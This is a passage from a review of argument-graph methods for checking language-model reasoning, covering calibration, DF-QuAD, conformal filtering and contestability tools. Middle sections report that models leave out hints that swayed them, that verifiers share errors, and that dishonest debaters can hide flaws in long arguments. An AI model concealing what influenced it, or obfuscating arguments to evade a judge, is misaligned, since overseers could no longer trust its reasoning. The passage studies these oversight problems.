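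| Source of the arguments' scores | Gemma 2, neutral claim | Gemma 2, own score for claim | GPT-4o mini, neutral claim | GPT-4o mini, own score for claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 68.2 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 81.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 51.6 | 74.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Eccentricity | 50.4 | 71.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 |
| LUQ | 56.0 | 71.4 | 61.0 | 78.0 |

Asking the model for a percentage gave the highest accuracy in 25 of the 36 settings. In the others, it trailed the best method by at most 2.8 points, and the difference was never significant. LUQ was best in ten settings, including all four with Llama 3.1 on claims that need several steps of reasoning. With Gemma 2, the differences between methods mostly disappeared when the model also scored the claim, because that score largely determined the verdict.

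Agreement between samples may be a poor measure of an argument's quality. A model can repeat the same misconception ten times, or write ten different good arguments for a true claim. Zhou and colleagues suggest that comparing meanings also becomes harder as texts get longer.

But the comparison was probably unfair to the sampling methods. Their raw scores didn't run from 0 to 1, so the researchers ranked them, divided them into 20 equal groups and spread the groups across that range. Some arguments therefore got scores near 0 even if all the arguments were good. The researchers acknowledge that this probably lowered accuracy. They also ran each setting only once and did not test the probability of the word "true" as a score.

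### How well current models state their confidence

The best recent models are fairly well calibrated on some tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

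Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, well behind Google's previous generation.

Results also vary by task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, but above 0.4 for several older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating, the gap was only 0.008.

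Sánchez found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy in a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Given only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but the grader marked only 82.9% of the answers correct. When Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were correct. The grader's mistakes probably exaggerate GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence, and 41 questions, each asked three times, are too few to measure it precisely.

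If a model gave arguments similar scores, the scores would be little help in telling which argument was better. DF-QuAD lowers a neutral claim's score only from 0.5 to 0.49 when the claim has one supporter and two attackers, each scored 0.98.

ArgLLMs also score arguments they wrote themselves, which could make them overconfident. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own. Attributing the answers to the user improved calibration. The ArgLLM prompt already presents each argument as text for an analyst to assess, so it may avoid much of this bias.

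Other sources of base scores are worth testing, because in the same study the probability of the word "true" was better calibrated than a stated percentage in all six models, although its calibration error was still between 0.11 and 0.65. The models had to rate all four options for each question, and three of the four options were wrong. An ArgLLM that writes an argument for each side faces a similar task, because it always has to rate an argument for the wrong side.

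### Changing the formula or the threshold

Even with the same graph and base scores, the verdict can depend on the semantics. *ArgLLM-App* lets users choose between DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and a third formula. Quadratic energy adds up the supporters' strengths to get S and the attackers' to get A. With d = S − A and h = d² / (1 + d²), the strength of a claim with base score b is:

- b + (1 − b) × h if d is positive
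- b − b × h if d is negative
- b if d is 0

Alfano and colleagues propose several new semantics. With their default weighting, one version simplifies to b + d × |d| / (2 × (S + A)), where any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. The table applies all three formulas to a neutral claim.

| Supporters | Attackers | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | New semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
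| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.511 | 0.507 |
| 0.85 and one paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.639 | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| 0.85 and two paraphrases | 0.70 | 0.648 | 0.887 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.425 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.190 | 0.368 | 0.350 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the claim in the fourth row is "false" under DF-QuAD and "true" under the other two formulas. The last row comes from Alfano and colleagues' example of a debate about AI and jobs. Its claim is "false" under all three formulas at a threshold of 0.5. With the thresholds of one third and two thirds used in the trained system described earlier, it is still "false" under DF-QuAD but "uncertain" under the other two.

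Paraphrases distort the results much more under the formulas that add strengths. With those same thresholds, one paraphrase changes the verdict from "uncertain" to "true" under quadratic energy and the new semantics. Under DF-QuAD, no number of paraphrases can raise this claim above 0.65, because the combined support cannot exceed 1.

The new semantics does better in other cases. Suppose 50 arguments support a neutral claim and 52 attack it, all with a strength of 1. Quadratic energy gives the claim 0.1, the same as with two attackers and no supporters. The new formula divides by the total strength of the arguments and gives 0.48, which better reflects an almost even debate. Alfano and colleagues also prove that their semantics satisfy 12 principles from earlier research, such as that a claim should weaken when its attackers outweigh its supporters. None of the principles requires a strength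 of 0.7 to mean that 70% of such claims are true.

The same gap makes it hard to justify a threshold. Suppose the clinic's reminders cost £1,000 and would save £5,000 if they worked. They would be worth sending if they had more than a 20% chance of working. The manager can't apply that threshold to an uncalibrated strength without first finding out how often past forecasts with similar strengths came true.

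### Adding up possible worlds

In probabilistic argumentation, the numbers are defined as probabilities. In one version, each argument has a probability of being present, and each combination of present and absent arguments is a possible world. A program applies one of Dung's semantics in every world and adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which a given argument is accepted.

In the clinic's first debate, B attacks A by objecting that the trial excluded patients without phones, and C attacks B by pointing out that nearly all of this clinic's patients have one. Suppose A, B and C are present with independent probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The grounded semantics accepts A in three worlds:

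| Arguments present | Probability |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012 |
| A and C | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.108 |
| A, B and C | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 |

The total is 0.552, the same strength that DF-QuAD gave A when these numbers were base scores. The two methods always give the same result on trees that contain only attacks, provided the arguments are independent. When a claim has both supporters and attackers, DF-QuAD subtracts one combined strength from the other, and its result no longer has this interpretation.

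Even here, 0.552 is the probability that A is present and survives the objections. It isn't the probability that reminders will work, since they could work even if this argument for them fails. The input numbers also have to be real probabilities, and a model's stated confidence may not be one.

Possible worlds can handle duplicates correctly. If two attackers paraphrase each other and each has a probability of 0.70, a modeller can make them present in exactly the same worlds. The probability that at least one is present is then 0.70, not the 0.91 it would be if they were independent. But someone must specify how the arguments depend on one another, and 20 uncertain arguments produce over a million worlds. Alfano and colleagues note that these calculations can be very hard, whereas the time needed to evaluate a QBAF without loops grows in proportion to its size.

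### Dropping claims to meet a stated error rate

Conformal methods attach a probability to a whole answer by removing its least certain parts. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 version. This version splits an answer into sub-claims, scores each for its risk of being wrong, and keeps only those below a threshold. The method sets the threshold using past answers with known errors.

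Suppose the clinic's manager has 99 past answers in which people have checked every sub-claim, and she will accept a 10% error rate. For each answer, she writes down the model's highest confidence in a false sub-claim, or 0 if no sub-claim was false. She sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.82. She then deletes every sub-claim in a new answer that has a confidence of 0.82 or less.

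In general, with n past answers and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the number in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is:

P(every remaining sub-claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the past answers and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new answer's number is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. If the number is within the threshold, the manager deletes every false sub-claim. The guarantee would not hold if she set the threshold using biographies and applied it to medical forecasts.

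The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, because only their order matters, so argument strengths could be used instead. Poor scores don't break the guarantee, but they make the filter delete more true sub-claims. Even an answer with every sub-claim deleted counts as a success, because it contains no errors. The quality of the result therefore depends on how many sub-claims survive, as *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains.

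The error rate is also an average over all answers. If 80% of questions are easy, and filtered answers are fully correct for 95% of the easy questions but only 70% of the hard ones, then 90% of all filtered answers are fully correct. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for different groups of questions.

Filtering sub-claims one by one can also remove a claim that the rest of the argument needs. For example, the filter might delete the statement that the two clinics' patients are similar but keep the forecast that depends on it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by using a graph of which claims depend on which. The method assumes the graph is correct, but the true dependencies may be unavailable.

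A solver's proof, by comparison, requires a formal description, but it holds in every case the description covers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, argues that neither kind of guarantee is simply stronger than the other and that a system can use both. Applying the conformal guarantee to the clinic's forecast would require similar forecasts with known outcomes. The filter also could not add the other clinic's fee, because it can only delete sub-claims.

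## Can a model's own arguments be used to check the model?

In most of the systems described so far, a language model writes the arguments that are supposed to test its own conclusion. What we can learn from those arguments depends on how the model arrived at them.

Suppose the clinic's manager sees a graph in which the trial supports the forecast and a difference between the two clinics attacks it. An ArgLLM uses a formula to compute its verdict from the graph, so if she deletes the attacking argument, she can work out how much the forecast's strength changes. But a model could also have reached its verdict first and written the graph to justify it. Deleting an argument would then change nothing, because the verdict never depended on the graph. Or a second model could have extracted the graph from the finished answer. At best, that graph shows the argument given in the answer, and the extraction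 may add mistakes.

Freedman and colleagues describe their trained system's verdicts as faithful "by construction" to the arguments and scores behind them. This is true only when the system calculates the verdict from the argument graph, and it applies only to that calculation, not to the model's choice of arguments and scores.

For example, suppose the manager mentions in her prompt that she has already paid for the reminder service. Without this remark, the model would give the supporting argument a score of 0.5 and the attacking one 0.6, so a neutral forecast would end at 0.45. With the remark, it would raise the supporting argument's score to 0.9, and the forecast would end at 0.65. DF-QuAD computes both results correctly, and the payment appears in neither graph. The manager could discover the remark's influence by running the prompt with and without it, but not by reading the graph.

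A justification written afterwards can still be useful. If the manager only wants to know whether the forecast is well supported, she can judge the argument on its merits, regardless of how the model produced it. Faithfulness matters when she wants to know what influenced the model or to predict what it will conclude about another clinic.

### How often models leave out what influenced them

Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

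Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

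These percentages are rough because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the best and worst models is much wider, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

Which text a person reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared models' thinking, the text they generate before answering, with their answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer.

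| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |

A graph extracted from the answers alone would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of cases. Reading the thinking would help a great deal, but the study used a keyword search, and the text can mention a hint without disclosing that the model relied on it.

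A model's written steps may also have little effect on its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, on judging the sentiment of short texts and solving school maths problems. Individual steps were necessary to the answer less than 18% of the time. Some unnecessary steps may be harmless, since a model may not need any steps to recognise an angry review, and one step may repeat another.

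*RFEval* (2026) describes "silent corrections", in which a model makes an error in its written reasoning and later corrects it without noting the change. A checker that follows the written steps could therefore reject a correct conclusion. The paper also finds that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good outputs, can make reasoning less faithful.

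### Answering sub-questions in separate prompts

One way to limit the influence of a stray remark is to leave it out of the prompts where the model does most of its reasoning. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using 1,200 questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In one method, the model divided a question into sub-questions and answered everything in a single prompt. In a second, it answered each sub-question in a fresh prompt that did not contain the original question, then combined the answers. In the clinic example, the second method would use a prompt about how far missed appointments fell in the trial, without mentioning the manager's payment.

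| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one prompt | Sub-questions in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to mistakes inserted in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy after a misleading cue (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Separate prompts made the answers depend more on the written reasoning and less on misleading cues, but lowered accuracy by about four points. Splitting the question within one prompt did not protect against the cues, and accuracy fell further than with chain of thought. The protection therefore seems to come from separating the prompts.

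Answering sub-questions in separate prompts only partly protects against cues in the original question, because the model still reads that question when it chooses the sub-questions and when it combines the answers. A cue could lead it to ask only about the trial's benefits, for example. The experiment also used a single model that is now very old. The hint studies of 2025 and 2026 show that newer models still fail to mention some influences on their answers, but those studies tested ordinary reasoning, so they don't show how well separate prompts would work today.

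### Questioning a model about its argument

Another approach is to challenge the argument and see how well the model defends it. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, did this with nine models and 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. The test had four phases:

1. The model gave a verdict, and the researchers kept the reasoning before it separate from the justification presented to the reader.
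2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argumentation scheme in each text and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The original model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

The judges found at least one failure in 18.2% of 6,778 scorings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of these cases, failing 54.8% and 50.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 failed 1.0% of the time. Llama's result is doubtful because it often did not follow the required answer format, so the system could not separate its reasoning from its justification.

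The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and a person settled the rest. This agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time.

Nearly all the failures concerned whether the claims were sufficient. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1% of scorings. More often they weakened a claim when challenged, and low-scoring defences contained more words such as "might" and "could". But weakening a claim can be the right response. If the clinic's manager asked what else changed during the trial, a good answer might be that the model has no information about that and that the forecast is less certain than first stated. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one.

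The models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison was biased towards the reasoning, because a model could see both texts when defending its reasoning but only the justification when defending the justification. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was a summary supplied by the provider. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so the researchers could not score it.

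The justification also used a different scheme from the reasoning in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how often the reasoning appealed to consequences. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because a single model assigned all the labels.

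A model that passes this test can answer the standard objections to its argument. It may still have reached its verdict for reasons that aren't in the argument, and it may be able to defend a wrong answer when the question has a right one.

### When the verifier shares the mistake

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both a subject and a judge in that study. GPT-5.4 rated Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did, which suggests that self-judging did not cause the poor result. But agreement between two judges is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes.

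When the same model writes, scores and verifies an argument, a single error can pass all three steps. Suppose the trial tested phone calls from a nurse, but the model treats it as a trial of text messages. The model writes that the trial supports text reminders, gives the argument a score of 0.9, and confirms the claim when prompted to verify it. The argument then appears well checked in the graph, although all three steps rely on the same error.

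Using a second model to check the first helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. If one model gives 100 wrong answers, and the model checking them would also get 40 of those questions wrong, the second model will approve about 24 of the mistakes because it would have given the same answers. It would approve about 13 if its errors were random.

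More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Wrong answer keys may explain part of this. Both question sets in the study came from a test called MMLU, and Young cites an error rate of about 6.7% in its answer key. When the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in newer models that judged which of two responses was better. They converted the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

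effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three judges counted as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. The formula describes how much the average error rate varies, so it doesn't imply that 1.4 judges would vote as accurately as three. The table shows results on 400 general pairs of responses, except for the last column, which gives majority-vote accuracy on 300 pairs about safety.

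| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct, general | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All six strong models and the five open ones, one prompt each | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

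Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent. It improved the vote on the safety pairs, where the strong models were only slightly better than the weak ones. On the general pairs, the three strongest models did better without the weak ones, whose extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of more independent errors.

Using a different kind of judge may not avoid the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The paper notes that disagreement among the human raters could explain some of this overlap.

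Checking against a document is more independent, because the document's contents don't depend on the model. If the manager gives the verifier the trial report, the verifier can find that nurses made phone calls. But it could still misread the report, and several verifiers could make the same mistake.

People can also check a small sample of cases themselves. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a sample to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share, before choosing a voting rule. On eight factuality datasets, however, their selection method chose an ordinary majority vote every time.

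### Arguments that are too long to search

A long argument can be wrong even when nobody, including the model that wrote it, can find the faulty step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano had been testing debate as a way to supervise AI, in which two debaters defend different answers and divide their dispute into smaller and smaller questions until a human judge can decide one. They hoped that an honest debater could always steer the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

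Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater can prove that factors exist, so at least one of the two claims must be false, but doesn't know enough about the factors to say which. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, almost every piece the judge examines will contain no factor.

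Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that flaws in such an argument are unusually hard to find. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments with human debaters. For every question they had been studying, they thought someone could construct a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one, though they give examples rather than a success rate.

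If an argument needs every one of its steps, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is sound is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. Small doubts about individual steps can therefore add up to a large doubt about the argument.

| Steps | Chance that all are sound if each is 99% likely to be | Chance that all are sound if each is 99.9% likely to be | Chance that ten random checks include a single faulty step |
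|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 20% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 2% |

If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, the right confidence in each step is 99%, even though the argument as a whole certainly fails. To tell this argument from a sound one, a judge would have to distinguish 99% from 100% confidence at every step. The judge can't solve this by rejecting all long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up an honest physics argument that already had about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out.

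An argument graph can make this worse. If someone enters the 100 steps as separate supporters of a neutral claim, each with a strength of 0.99, DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of almost exactly 1, although there is only a 37% chance that all the steps hold. DF-QuAD treats supporters as alternative reasons, but the conclusion here depends on all of them. Anyone building the graph has to combine steps that depend on one another into a single argument and score it by the chance that they all hold.

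### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and divides its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a statement that a human can judge. The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward increases with the size of the error.

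Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

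The paper proves that an honest prover can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator, provided it knows the answers to all the subclaims and its argument is stable. It also proves that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without needing vastly more computation. If training reaches the right equilibrium and an honest prover would meet both conditions on nearly all questions, the trained prover will answer nearly all of them correctly.

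Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. (This ρ is unrelated to the correlation above.) The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%.

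The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. With three levels, the drug argument needs on the order of 64 debates, and the argument that depends on all ten subclaims needs on the order of 1,000. The computation the estimator is allowed also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, so the theory suits arguments that divide into only a few parts at a time.

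The original main theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrects by changing the definition of stability. If an argument is not stable enough, the rules still discourage dishonesty, but they may also reject a true argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where one wrong step invalidates the argument, and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

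No experiment in the paper tests whether language models trained this way become more honest. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by constructing it from the correct answers, which a real system wouldn't have, so training would have to find one by other means. The guarantees also apply to average rewards over many questions, not to any single answer, and they don't cover systematic errors in the human judgements at the end.

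The clinic's forecast would be hard to defend under these rules, because it rests on one trial and fails if the patients differ, the fee caused the fall or the clinic already sends reminders. A forecast based on a dozen independent trials at different clinics would be more stable, since two or three could be flawed without changing the conclusion.

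## Does the structure help people find and correct errors?

A user who disagrees with a chatbot can object in the next message, but as Freedman and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the model will respond to the objection as intended. In an ArgLLM, the user can instead change a score or add an argument, and a fixed formula recalculates the verdict. Freedman and colleagues proved which way such a change can move the verdict. Experiments have so far only partly tested whether people correct more verdicts than they make wrong.

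### What contestability guarantees

The guarantee depends on whether an argument is pro or con. An argument is pro if the path from it to the main claim contains an even number of attacks, including zero, and con if the number is odd. In the clinic's first debate, B attacks A, the argument for reminders, so B is a con argument with respect to A. C attacks B, so its path to A contains two attacks and C is a pro argument.

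DF-QuAD has two properties in any tree of arguments, however deep or wide:

- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the main claim's strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the main claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

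Lowering a score works the same way in reverse. With base scores of 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.9 for C, A ended at 0.552. Suppose the clinic's manager learns that the registration forms behind C, a reason on A's side, are years out of date, and lowers C to 0.5. B then rises from 0.08 to 0.4, A falls to 0.36, and the verdict changes from "true" to "false".

The properties specify the direction of the change but not its size, which can be zero. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, the combined attack is also 1, so a second attacker adds nothing. According to Freedman and colleagues, the quadratic energy model satisfies stronger versions of both properties, which require the claim's strength to change.

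In the published example, an ArgLLM wrongly labelled a claim from the multi-step reasoning set as false, largely because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A reader could see that the argument was fallacious, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true". For a neutral claim with one supporter and one attacker, the same change in the attacker's score reverses the verdict whenever the supporter's strength is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9. With a supporter at 0.7, for example, the claim's strength rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

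A mistaken user can overturn a correct verdict in the same way. With the trial supporting the clinic's forecast at 0.8 and the other clinic's fee attacking it at 0.9, the forecast ended at 0.45, which counts as false. Suppose that verdict is correct, because the fee caused the whole fall and reminders do nothing. If the manager believes that fees don't affect attendance and lowers the fee argument's score to 0.5, the forecast rises to 0.65 and counts as true. DF-QuAD still satisfies both properties, since neither depends on whether the user is right.

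People who can change a decision may also lack good grounds for changing it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks the grounds for challenging an algorithm's decision in four levels. The strongest ground is that the decision gets the actual outcome wrong, and the second strongest is that it misjudges what the information about the case warrants. The paper argues that explanations can establish only the two weaker grounds, even when people add their own intuitions. At best, explanations reveal that the system misjudges some similar case. People need other kinds of evidence to establish the two stronger grounds.

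### What users can see and change

*ArgLLM-App* displays the graph as boxes joined by green lines for support and red lines for attack. Each box has a slider for the argument's base score and buttons for adding a supporter or an attacker. Users can also upload PDFs for the model to draw on when it writes the arguments. The claim in the published example is that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030.

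The developers limit the graph to two layers to avoid overloading users, but at the widest setting every argument has four supporters and four attackers. That makes eight arguments in the first layer and 64 in the second, so a user looking for one bad score would have 72 to inspect.

The sliders can also mislead users. A user who rejects an argument will probably move its slider to 0 and expect it to stop counting. But under DF-QuAD, an argument with a base score of 0, a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.3 still ends with a strength of 0.5. To remove its influence, the user has to weaken or remove its supporter as well.

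Users can also type new information into a chat window, and a language model classifies which argument it supports or attacks. If the manager types that the other clinic introduced a fee in the same month, the model has to classify this as an attack on the argument from the trial. The two properties apply only after the model has placed the new argument. If the model records the fee as support for the argument instead, the forecast can't become weaker.

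Vink and colleagues' system, GroundWork, gives the user more control over what enters the argument. A model first extracts claims, grounds, warrants and the other Toulmin parts from the user's documents into a graph. This graph stays fixed, and the user builds a separate working graph from it. The model can propose additions to the working graph, but the user must accept them before they enter. Users can mark each part as confirmed, questioned or rejected, trace it to its source passage, or set it aside to see what the claim looks like without it.

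In GroundWork, a language model writes the overall judgement, instead of a fixed formula like DF-QuAD calculating it. When the user changes the graph, the system updates its count of supporting and opposing items and marks the old summary as out of date, and the model writes a new judgement. The user can see exactly what changed in the graph but has no guarantee about how the judgement will change as a result.

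In one scenario that Vink and colleagues wrote to demonstrate GroundWork, a researcher enters the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds 16 items of evidence in favour and four against. Colouring them by source shows that 12 of the 16 supporting items come from four studies in mice. In the patient trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the drug combined with an existing therapy, compared with 36.0% on the existing therapy alone. None of the papers states the warrant for moving from mice to patients, so GroundWork labels it as inferred. The researcher can then question the warrant and narrow the claim to mice.

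The clinic's answer relies on a similar unstated step, so a display like this might help its manager. But Vink and colleagues designed the scenario themselves, and it can't show how often real users would notice such a gap. In sessions of about an hour, their four experts answered questions about how they already worked, then watched a guided demonstration of the system. The experts did not use the system to solve problems with known answers.

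The experts' comments show why counting items for and against can mislead. The lawyer said that a supreme court's ruling outweighs those of lower courts, and the immunologist discounted papers that had not passed peer review. Sixteen supporting items may therefore count for less than four opposing ones. GroundWork records an item's source and its role in the argument, but leaves the user to judge its weight.

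### Corrections that carry over to later cases

A correction in ArgLLM-App affects only one graph. If the manager lowers a bad argument's score, the model may still write the same argument for another clinic and give it the old score. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system that reuses the corrected argument.

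ArgEval builds one general graph of arguments for each possible decision and attaches a condition to each argument. The researchers tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four sets of clinical guidelines. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general functioning. For each patient, a language model extracts these details from the case description, a program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD computes the strength of each treatment from the remaining arguments.

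The test covered 360 artificial patients, one for each combination of four ages, three results of a tumour test, five levels of functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. With nine treatments for each patient, this made 3,240 recommendations. The researchers compared them with labels from a set of rules that an oncologist had reviewed.

The researchers then corrected the recommendations for one patient. ArgEval had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. For the radiotherapy, they slightly raised the scores of the two arguments against it and lowered those of the arguments for it. The graph for surgery already contained the right objections, but the model had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. So the researchers clarified the descriptions of two of the details the model had to extract.

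After the corrections, this version of ArgEval matched the labels on 87.8% of recommendations across all 360 patients, up from 80.1%, a gain of about 250 recommendations. The same language model also matched 87.8% when asked directly, without ArgEval.

The result shows that a good correction can spread to other cases, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose a version of ArgEval with moderate performance and made the corrections themselves, knowing the right answers. The artificial patients were also very similar. A third had a tumour in the thalamus, so one clarification could help up to 120 patients. A doctor's mistaken correction would spread just as widely. Dejl and colleagues leave tests with users to future work.

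### Finding errors in a graph of the reasoning

None of the papers on ArgLLMs, ArgLLM-App, ArgEval or GroundWork measures whether people make more accurate decisions with the system than without it. Freedman and colleagues leave tests with people to future work, and *ArgLLM-App* reports none. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which argues for AI systems that reason with people through argument, describes ArgLLMs and ArgRAG as feasible prototypes that work in constrained settings.

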